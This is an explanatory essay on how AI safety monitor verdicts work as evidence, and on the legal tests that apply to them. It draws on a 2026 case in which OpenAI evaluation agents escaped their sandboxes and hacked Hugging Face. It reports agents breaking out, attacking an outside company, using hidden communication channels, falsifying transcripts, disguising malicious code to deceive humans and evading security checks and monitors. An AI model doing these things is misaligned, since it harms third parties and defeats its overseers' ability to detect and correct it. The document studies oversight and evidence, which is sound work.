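# Using AI monitor verdicts as evidence in incident investigations

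## Monitor verdicts and what an investigation asks of them

AI developers use monitors, which are automated systems that read an AI system's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions and flag what looks unsafe. Monitors now spend much of their time on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or searching the web. A large developer runs far more agents than its staff could follow, so monitors review most of their work.

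A verdict is a monitor's recorded output on one item. Developers built monitors to trigger quick responses, such as blocking a reply or waking an engineer. After an incident, investigators find these verdicts in the files, and they can produce new ones by running a monitor over old records. Someone then wants to base a finding on them, meaning a conclusion that the investigation states as established, with its grounds.

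*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an agent incident as an event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. The paper argues that investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools to explain an incident. A monitor verdict is secondary evidence because it is an automated interpretation of an activity log.

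### From transcript to verdict

The raw material is a transcript, the stored record of one run of an AI system. It includes the agent's tool calls (requests to other software) and, if the developer keeps it, the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts).

One common kind of monitor is a classifier, a model that assigns an input to a category, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for software developers, gives a complete example in which the input is a single frame from a war film. The classifier returned thirteen scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harmful content. It flagged the frame for violence, which scored 0.86, but not for graphic violence, which scored 0.38. The record also includes an identifier and the model's name, but not the image or the thresholds. A reader can infer only that the threshold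 for violence is at most 0.86 and the threshold for graphic violence is above 0.38.

The verdict is correct under the category's definition, which covers any content that depicts violence, including a war film. But nobody was hurt, so an investigator who took the flag as a report of a violent event would have misread it. OpenAI similarly warns that the text of a model's refusal to help with something harmful can trigger a flag, because the refusal discusses the harm.

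The other common kind of monitor is an LLM judge, a language model instructed to assess a transcript and return a rating or decision. The operator writes instructions defining misbehaviour, and software sends them to the judge with the transcript. The software then extracts the rating from the reply, compares it with the operator's threshold, and logs the result. The judge often adds an explanation, but this is also model output and may not reflect how the model arrived at the rating.

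Log entries from agent monitors can contain very little information. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews the reasoning and actions of customers' agents while the agents keep working, but does not specify what kind of model does the reviewing. An alert contains identifiers for the affected request and response, a category of concern, and a reason field, which describes the category and may be empty. Another field records whether the system paused the request, but "true" means only that the system registered a block, and the agent may have already finished the action.

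A person then reviews what the agent did. OpenAI tells customers to compare this with the work they intended and to check for changes already made. The file now contains two judgements, the monitor's and the reviewer's, which an investigator has to keep separate.

### Right and wrong verdicts

A monitor that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The bottom row of the table gives the two rates that describe how well it does.

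| | Behaviour occurred | Behaviour did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | True positive | False positive |
| Monitor does not flag | False negative (a miss) | True negative |
| Rate for the column | Sensitivity, or recall: true positives ÷ all cases where it occurred | False positive rate: false positives ÷ all cases where it did not |

If an operator lowers the threshold, the monitor catches more true cases but also flags more harmless ones. A verdict therefore means little without the sensitivity and false positive rate at the threshold in force, and developers do not always publish them. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives one summary figure per category for OpenAI's moderation classifier, including 0.875 for violence and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Each figure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across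 all thresholds, so an investigator cannot use it to work out either rate at the threshold that produced a given flag. The tests date from September 2024, and the figures cover only text, so they do not apply to the frame from the war film.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. They reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory, an internal server for software packages, which they also used as an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their tasks. About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack, according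 to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

The case shows why the date of a verdict matters. A monitor produces an original verdict when the monitored system runs, and a retrospective verdict when it is run later over stored records. OpenAI already had monitors reading chains of thought in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but it acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not switched them on for these evaluations. So no original verdicts on the agents' reasoning exist. The only monitor verdicts on that reasoning are retrospective, and they come from OpenAI's reviews of millions of past runs and from sweeps (runs of one monitor over a whole collection of transcripts) by the research group METR.

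OpenAI made its monitor more sensitive for these reviews, using what the investigation had already learned about the behaviour. This is a sensible way to find more cases, but a poor way to find out what a monitor would have caught at the time. OpenAI also claims that its present system, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI gives no false positive rate and does not say whether it had tuned the system on this incident. A page also does not stop anything by itself, as the events of June had already shown.

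### What a verdict may have to prove

People offer verdicts in support of four different claims:

1. Occurrence: the system did the thing in question.
2. Frequency: it did so this often.
3. Absence: it did not do so.
4. Notice: the operator was told something, at a certain time.

To establish that the flagged behavior occurred, an investigation needs the flag to be a true positive. This is often the easiest claim to check, because someone can read the transcript.

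Frequency is harder to establish, because investigators use a monitor to count when there is too much for people to read. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI used retrospective verdicts to chart misbehaviour over a training run. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, while its more serious forms rose sharply. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol over more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That supports the conclusion that Astra engaged in half as much of this misbehaviour only if the monitor is about equally good at catching both models. There is some reason to doubt that it is, because the same document reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade the monitors when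 testers ask it to. Some of the difference could be misbehaviour by Astra that the monitor missed.

A claim that a behavior was absent depends entirely on the sensitivity of the search for it. OpenAI reports that it found little evidence of agents trying to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders, but how reassuring this is depends on how many such attempts the search would have caught. In a note dated 9 September and added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Flags can also be missing because nothing was monitoring the runs. The ExploitGym runs of early July have no original flags from chain-of-thought monitors because no such monitor was running.

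An alert can be evidence of notice, meaning what an operator was told, even if the monitor's verdict was wrong. The investigator needs proof that the alert fired, with its time, wording and recipient. The verdict has to be the original, because one produced in August cannot have informed anyone in June.

### The alerts of 27 June and 5 July

Two alerts preceded the attack on Hugging Face. Both came from ordinary security monitoring of networks and servers, and neither involved a judgement about an AI system's reasoning.

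On 27 June a security tool reported a port sweep, a check of many machines for open network connections, inside OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before, and by 29 June they were running their own code in it.

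Late on 4 July, the agents' activity took the server down. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had regained internet access within minutes of midnight on 8 July.

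This is strong evidence of notice. The tool's accuracy at detecting port sweeps hardly matters, because it fired, people read the alert, and they then found something worse than a port sweep. But neither alert concerned Hugging Face, and only the on-call staff were shown to have notice. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response on 5 and 6 July were unaware of the message board, which responders had come across eight days earlier and another internal team had seen in use in late May. Establishing who knew what at that level takes tickets, messages and interviews, because an alert log can't settle it.

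OpenAI's report is also vaguer than it should be about when the 27 June alert occurred. It gives only the date, and the table of key events at the end omits the alert. The same table gives the time of the 19 July alert, which finally led to the discovery, to the minute.

Outsiders have done little to test this part of the story. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and its partner Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their investigation was also short, with three people on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings but did not list which ones. The account of both alerts therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own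 word. It is unflattering to the company, which makes it easier to believe, at least on the point that the alerts fired.

What the company should have done about them is a separate dispute. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the accompanying blog post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The tool's accuracy does matter here, because staff who get false alarms every day have a better excuse for dismissing one. That excuse is weak for 27 June, when the responders investigated the alert and confirmed that something odd was happening.

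Records other than alerts can also prove notice. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays New York Times reporting that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. If the emails are as described, they are far more direct evidence of what executives knew than a port-sweep alert is.

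### Leads and evidence

Investigators use a lead to decide where to look and evidence to support what they find. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) require evidence to support findings that withstand outside challenge, whether in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. They observe that the people who run AI systems usually treat logs as operational telemetry, used to keep a service healthy, and not as material that someone may later contest. OpenAI's guidance on its own alerts fits that description. According to the guidance, a flag means that the agent's actions need review but does not establish that the agent went against its instructions, and the alerts are not a complete audit history.

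Investigators can tell whether a verdict served as a lead or as evidence by setting it aside and checking whether the finding still stands. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual account activity around Artifactory. Nothing at that point suggested a link with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response to the breach. It had also come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its investigation. The conclusion that the two were linked would be just as strong without the alert, so the alert served as a very good lead.

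Acting on a lead requires much less evidence than making a finding. Under a rule that OpenAI adopted after the incident, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Presuming that the alert is true makes sense when missing an attack would do much more harm than pausing. An investigator who applied the same presumption in a report would be treating misbehaviour as established only because nobody had disproved it within 30 minutes.

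Some findings would have no support if the monitor verdicts were removed. OpenAI's charts of misbehaviour during training, for example, summarise verdicts on more runs than its staff could read. In such cases the verdict is the evidence, and its weight depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a flag is if the behaviour occurred than if it did not.

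## Legal and forensic tests for conclusions made by machines

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a safety monitor's verdict is admissible or how much it proves. But courts have spent decades deciding how to treat evidence from breath-test machines, DNA software and accounting systems. Their rules separate questions that are easy to confuse in an incident report, such as whether a record is genuine and whether the method that produced it works.

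The US federal courts have some of the most developed rules. Many states follow similar rules, but California, where two suits against OpenAI are pending, has its own evidence code.

### The Daubert factors and Rule 702

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to screen scientific testimony before a jury hears it. It suggested five factors for them to consider:

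1. whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
2. whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it;
3. its known or potential error rate;
4. whether standards control how people use it;
5. whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

The list is a guide, and a judge can give some factors more weight than others. In 1999 the Court extended the screening to experts with technical knowledge, which would include an engineer who runs a monitor.

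An LLM judge does well on the first factor because it is easy to test. Researchers can run it on thousands of transcripts whose answers they already know, while testing a human examiner on that many would take years. Peer review is of limited help because most published papers deal with LLM judges in general, whereas the judge in a given case is one model with one set of instructions and one threshold. Someone needs to have measured the error rate of that combination on transcripts like the ones in dispute.

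The fourth factor could be a problem for OpenAI's reviews of its past runs, because the company adjusted its monitor for them. An opposing expert would want to know who approved the change and whether anyone had written down beforehand what would count as misbehaviour.

As for general acceptance, developers accept monitors as a way to decide what people should look at, which is a different purpose from proof. OpenAI has warned its customers about this, and the warning could be used against anyone who offers OpenAI's flags as proof.

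To have expert testimony admitted under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party must show that the testimony will help the jury or judge, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, and that it comes from reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. A 2023 amendment added that the party must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony meets these requirements. Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been treating the requirements as matters of weight to be argued in front of the jury.

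The "more likely than not" standard applies here to the method. A judge could find a monitor reliable by that standard and admit its verdict, and the jury could still decide that the flag was a false positive.

Rule 702 would normally apply to a monitor's verdict through the person who testifies about it, such as the engineer who ran the monitor or an outside investigator. An expert who testifies only that the LLM judge gave a transcript nine out of ten adds very little. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a trial judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so. An expert who has read the transcript and can point to the command the agent ran is in a much better position, although the finding then rests on the transcript rather than the monitor's score.

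### Foundational validity and validity as applied

The Daubert factors do not specify how much testing is enough. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel that advised President Obama, was more specific in a 2016 report on forensic methods that compare features, such as fingerprint, firearm and DNA analysis. The report distinguished two kinds of validity.

A method has foundational validity if empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Validity as applied requires that the examiner in the case at hand be capable of using the method reliably, actually have done so, and claim no more for the result than the studies support. The panel matched the first to Rule 702's requirement that methods be reliable, and the second to its requirement that they be reliably applied.

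Some methods depend on an examiner's judgement, which can't be fully written down. The panel wanted these methods tested in black-box studies, in which many examiners judge samples whose true origin the researchers know, and it refused to accept long experience as a substitute. It concluded from two such studies that fingerprint comparison is valid, but that the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to the other. It found only one properly designed study for firearms, which it considered too few. Courts don't have to follow the report. The Justice Department disputed its reasoning in 2021, and judges have continued to admit firearms evidence, sometimes with limits on what the expert can claim.

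An LLM judge is more like a fingerprint examiner than a breath-test machine. Its explanations may mislead, so the only way to measure its accuracy is to compare its answers with known ones. The result applies only to the behaviour and kind of transcript tested. PCAST set similar limits for DNA software, accepting it for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA, and asking for more evidence before anyone relied on it for harder mixtures. Similarly, a judge that has passed a test on short transcripts of single coding agents has no established accuracy on a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents, like the one on Hugging Face.

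To show validity as applied, investigators would have to establish that they ran the same judge as the study, with the same instructions and threshold, and that it received the whole transcript. They also have to describe the results without overstating them. An investigator who writes "40 attacks" when a monitor flagged 40 transcripts has failed this part of the test, however good the monitor is.

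### What DNA software cases suggest about access

DNA-mixture programs are the closest precedent for a monitor's verdict. When a sample contains DNA from several people, these programs compute a likelihood ratio for the claim that the suspect contributed, and no analyst can check the ratio by hand.

In *State v. Pickett*, New Jersey prosecutors used a program called TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett, a murder defendant, to a handgun and a ski mask. Pickett's lawyers asked to examine the source code, which ran to about 170,000 lines. The company behind TrueAllele considered the code a trade secret and offered an inspection at which the lawyers could take only handwritten notes. The trial judge sided with the prosecution. In February 2021 an appeals court reversed the decision and ordered the company's code disclosed under a protective order, reasoning that the defence could not properly challenge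 the program's reliability without independent access to it.

The court had some reason to think reading code finds things that validation studies miss. An outside expert who examined a New York City program for analyzing DNA mixtures found that it discarded some of the data, using a function the city's laboratory had not disclosed.

Other courts have been less demanding. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a murder conviction that relied on TrueAllele, although the defence had never seen the code. The court found that scientists generally accepted the program, largely because of its validation studies. A developer that refuses to disclose a monitor's code therefore has some precedent for doing so, but only if it can produce good studies. Those studies also have to cover the laboratory that produced the data. In 2016, a New York judge excluded the result of a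 rival program, STRmix, from Nick Hillary's murder trial because the laboratory that produced the DNA data had not validated STRmix for its own work. TrueAllele's developer had already found the same data inconclusive.

*Pickett* carries over only partly to an LLM judge. The judge is a language model, and nobody can find a mistake by reading its billions of numerical parameters. A challenger would learn much more from running it on test transcripts. But the software around the model can have ordinary bugs. If it silently cut long transcripts to fit the model's input limit, for example, the judge would never receive the end of a long attack. Someone reading the code would probably notice that fault, which is very similar to the one that discarded DNA data.

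### Authentication and hearsay

Rule 702 applies to expert testimony, but a party can also offer a machine's output in federal court as a record, and the rules for records are much less strict.

The party first has to authenticate the record, which means producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. One way to do this for a process or system, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to present evidence of how it works that shows it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic process generated the record, so nobody has to testify about it unless the other side objects. Rule 902(14) does the same for copies of electronic data, which people usually verify by hashing (computing a digital fingerprint of each copy). An OpenAI engineer could use these rules to certify that a log entry came from the company's monitor on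 a given date and that the copy in court matches it.

That would not show the verdict was right. Under the official note to Rule 902(13), which Furman quotes, the other side can still argue that a certified record is unreliable. Rule 901(b)(9) is more confusing, because its text mentions an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, discusses whether to abolish the rule for mixing up authentication with reliability. The drafting committee's reporter warned that abolishing it could make simple machine output harder to authenticate.

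The hearsay rule generally stops a party from proving a fact with a statement that someone made out of court, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. Courts mostly do not treat machine output as hearsay, because the federal rules define the speaker as a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker and its coordinates on a Google Earth satellite image were not hearsay because the program had generated them, although a marker that a person had placed and labelled would have been. California's Supreme Court took a similar view of red-light cameras in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014).

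Under this approach, an LLM judge's verdict is not hearsay, but a human reviewer's note about it is, and would need an exception such as the one for routine business records. The LLM's explanation is a harder case than a map marker because it reads like a witness's opinion, and courts developed their approach with much simpler machines in mind.

Calling machine output "not hearsay" also leaves a gap. Furman accepts that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI, since nobody can cross-examine a program, but worries that its unreliability may be hard to detect. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out in an article abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. In an incident case, the equivalent witness would be an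 on-call engineer who does not know how the monitor works and reports that it concluded an attack was under way.

Bellin would solve this by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts would exclude them unless an exception applied. Original verdicts would then probably be easier to admit than retrospective ones, because a monitor that runs every day produces something like a routine business record, whereas a retrospective sweep is usually a response to an incident.

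Two uses of verdicts avoid most of these difficulties. The first is to prove notice. If a party offers an alert only to show that staff received a warning, the hearsay rule does not apply, because the party isn't offering the alert as proof that it was correct. The second is to offer verdicts against the company that published them. If California offers OpenAI's technical report against OpenAI, the hearsay rule will not exclude it, because a party's own statements are generally admissible against it. OpenAI could still argue that its monitor is unreliable, but it would be disputing charts that it chose to publish.

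### Proposed Rule 707

The federal drafting committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap and released it for public comment in August 2025. Under the proposal, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Supporters argued that parties should not be able to avoid Rule 702 by offering machine output without an expert witness. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already doing this, especially in criminal cases.

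Opponents of the rule gave different reasons. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, objected that "machine-generated" covers much technology that is not AI, and that the rule would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. NACDL (2026), the US association of criminal defence lawyers, welcomed the effort but asked for a pause because the technology was changing quickly. One witness, in testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its January hearing, wanted standards written for machines so that judges would not have to adapt terms meant for human experts. Others thought there was no problem to solve yet.

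The most interesting objection is that the rule would invite bad evidence, which would defeat its purpose. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes a comment letter in which Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, responds that "the status quo already allows" parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. This seems correct, and adding conditions to something already permitted is unlikely to make it more common, unless lawyers read the rule as an endorsement.

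The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence", defined broadly enough to include an LLM judge, and requires a party offering such evidence to notify the other side in advance. The party must also show, among other things, that the evidence "reflects a reliable application of the principles and methods to the facts". It would ordinarily need an expert to show this, but a court could rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances.

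The note that accompanies the draft is more useful to an investigator than the rule. According to Furman, the committee expects judges to consider:

- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the opponent has access to it;
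- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works.

A court should usually exclude a system's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless an expert presents validation studies that show a low error rate. An LLM judge's verdicts would almost certainly need such studies to be admitted. OpenAI's retrospective verdicts would be hard to admit without a published false positive rate, though the company may hold better evidence than it has released.

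On 7 May the committee held back the revised draft so that technology experts could examine it first. Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee that supervises the drafting, had suggested this. The Standing Committee therefore received Rule 707 in June only as an information item. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, described this as a dramatic delay that would also give the committee time to digest a survey about AI of nearly 1,000 judges.

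The meeting with the experts was scheduled for 15 October, according to Lexvisio (2026). *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, which Lawyers for Civil Justice wrote for the meeting, describes the meeting's purpose as evaluating whether the AI rules were necessary at all. No new rule has resulted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the revised text will need another round of public comment before it can become law.

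### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when courts start by assuming that a computer is right. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the self-employed sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data.

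Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. The sub-postmasters could not produce such evidence. Fujitsu kept records of known errors, but the defendants could not see them. Its staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office long denied.

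In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat output from software, but the presumption was still in force when the call closed that April.

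A safety monitor's flag is not an accusation of theft, and an investigator who doubts it can often read the transcript, whereas the sub-postmasters had no comparable record to check Horizon against. Presuming that a monitor is reliable is more dangerous when investigators have only its verdicts, for instance because the developer has deleted the transcripts or will not release them. The presumption could also favour the operator. A company that assumes its monitor works will tend to read a month without flags as a month without misbehaviour, and outsiders will find that conclusion as hard to dispute as the sub-postmasters found the shortfalls Horizon reported.

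California courts apply a narrower presumption, that a printout accurately represents the information in the computer. In *Goldsmith*, the state's Supreme Court made clear that the presumption does not cover whether the information is true.

### How sure the decision-maker has to be

The rules described so far concern what a decision-maker can consider. The standard of proof is how convinced they must be, and it varies a good deal between forums.

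| Forum | Usual standard | What a monitor's verdict could support |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The company chooses, and may not write it down | Pausing a run, searching further or fixing a fault |
| Regulator's inquiry | Suspicion is often enough to start; a finding needs evidence that will survive a court challenge | Demands for records at the start; a finding only with evidence that the monitor was accurate |
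| Civil trial | More likely than not | A finding, if the court admits the verdict and the flag is probably correct |
| Criminal trial | Beyond reasonable doubt | Part of a case that also has transcripts, network logs and witnesses |

The same verdict can therefore be strong enough for one forum and too weak for another. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts is an extreme case because it puts the burden on whoever wants to continue.

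A conclusion can be misread when it is reused in a setting with a different standard of proof. Engineers might write "the agent exfiltrated credentials" in an internal review because that was the most plausible reading of a monitor's flag, and a lawyer might quote the sentence two years later as if someone had proved it. The engineers could avoid this by writing down the standard they used.

A monitor's verdict would also be of limited use in a criminal case against a company or its staff. Most serious offences require a guilty state of mind, and a verdict based on an agent's reasoning reveals nothing about what employees intended. An alert could still help to show what they knew.

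### The proceedings now open

Some of these questions may soon come before a judge. On 4 August 2026, MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general had directed OpenAI to keep everything relating to the intrusion at Hugging Face. In late September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Monitor alerts could support this claim, since it concerns whether OpenAI had notice.

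California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a lawsuit on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab faces.

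The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also relies heavily on notice. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The state makes these allegations on information and belief, and no court has tested them yet.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that number comes from monitor flags that people then checked, it is a minimum, because it excludes anything the monitors missed. The number also depends on what OpenAI counted as losing control. The state would need the underlying records to find out, and it complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

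Both suits are in state court, so Rule 702 will not govern them. For new scientific techniques, California judges still ask whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept the method, a test that the state's Supreme Court adopted in *People v. Kelly* (1976). If either side offers an LLM judge's count as a scientific result, the count may have to pass that test. The civil standard of proof will apply to the facts themselves.

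Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has disclosed that its model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays more of the Euronews report, adds that the Commission's AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Office's formal requests for information covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

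Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission would confirm only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. A fine could reach 3% of yearly sales.

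Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies, because it exempts research activities and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the exemption could be avoided by treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would focus less on whether each flag was correct than on what the companies had monitored and how they responded to alerts.

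The Act also allows fines for companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. A company that uses a monitor's count to report how often its agents misbehaved would be wise to include the monitor's error rates.

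## Searching transcripts with an AI judge after an incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left far more text than anyone could read. OpenAI gave the three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol as an LLM judge to sweep the collection twelve times, searching for one kind of behaviour each time. Much of what outsiders know about how the agents behaved depends on those sweeps, and METR was unusually open about the mistakes it found in them.

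### What the judge received and returned

On their first visit to OpenAI, at the end of July, the investigators had an analysis agent (an instance of Sol working through the data on its own) check 10 to 30 randomly chosen transcripts for a few behaviours, such as agents acknowledging that the attack was out of scope. METR names several of these checks and says its staff no longer remember the others. On the second visit, the investigators developed eight sweeps and ran them over all the transcripts they had at that point, roughly 285. OpenAI supplied a much larger set for the third visit, and the investigators added four more sweeps and ran all twelve over all the transcripts.

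Every sweep worked in the same way. Sol received one context window at a time, meaning a stretch of text that a model can take in at once, with instructions to look for a particular behaviour. The transcripts included the agents' raw chains of thought. Sol then listed the most relevant or interesting entries in that window, if there were any, an entry being a single item in the transcript. For each one it gave:

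- an explanation of what was happening;
- a subcategory, if one applied;
- a rating from 1 to 5, with a justification.

The rating measures how important or interesting an entry is, not how likely it is that the behaviour occurred. Sol assigns it using a rubric that the investigators wrote with AI assistance, and could give a 5 to a spectacular act that it had misunderstood. Keeping only the entries rated 4 or 5 would select the most dramatic ones and could drop trivial acts that certainly happened, but the remaining entries would not necessarily contain a smaller share of false positives.

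Sol also had to pick out the most relevant entries, which is different from returning a yes or no for each transcript. Someone has to decide what an agent must have done to count as taking part before a list of entries can support a statement such as "700 agents took part in the attack".

| Behaviour the sweep looked for | What came of it |
|---|---|
| Attacking Hugging Face | About 700 agents took part |
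| Communicating outside the main message board | Several other channels |
| Deleting or editing messages on the board | Some attempts, none of which appeared to succeed |
| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | No major target except OpenAI, on a quick reading |
| Large joint projects | Investigators had no time to read much of the analysis |
| Team structures and coordination | Investigators had no time to read much of the analysis |
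| Helping other agents without clear benefit to the agent's own task | Many examples |
| Deceiving humans | A few examples, such as harmless-sounding descriptions of malicious code |
| Evading automated security checks | Investigators read little of the final analysis and reported examples from the earlier, smaller run |
| Tampering with transcripts | Many attempts; follow-up work found at least 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls |
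| Manipulating the chain of thought to fool the scorer | No evidence, but many examples of something else |
| Alerting humans | Very few agents considered it, and none did it |

### Follow-up by agents and people

Sol did most of the follow-up as well. For each sweep, an analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest that covered every subcategory. It searched those entries' transcripts, and sometimes had a subagent read a whole transcript and answer questions about it. It then wrote up how common and serious the behaviour was, including the most noteworthy cases.

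People checked what they could by reading many of the messages on the board and selected passages from many transcripts. Analysis agents had picked most of those passages, OpenAI's researchers had picked some, and others were chosen at random. But the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and METR acknowledges that its staff "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent".

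This kind of checking is much better at catching false positives than misses. A person who reads a flagged entry can see the judge's mistake, but nobody reads an entry the judge passed over unless something else leads them to it. In one case, the search for deleted messages turned up agents communicating through the "property" fields of files on OpenAI's package server, a channel that the sweep for alternative communication should have found but missed.

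### Errors that the investigators found

The sweep for agents that tried to alert humans produced ten hits. Only three to six were real examples, and in those the agent briefly considered alerting humans but then did nothing. A report that used the unchecked count would have given up to about three times the true number. The error was easy to fix because anyone can read ten entries, but it would have been much harder to fix in a sweep with thousands.

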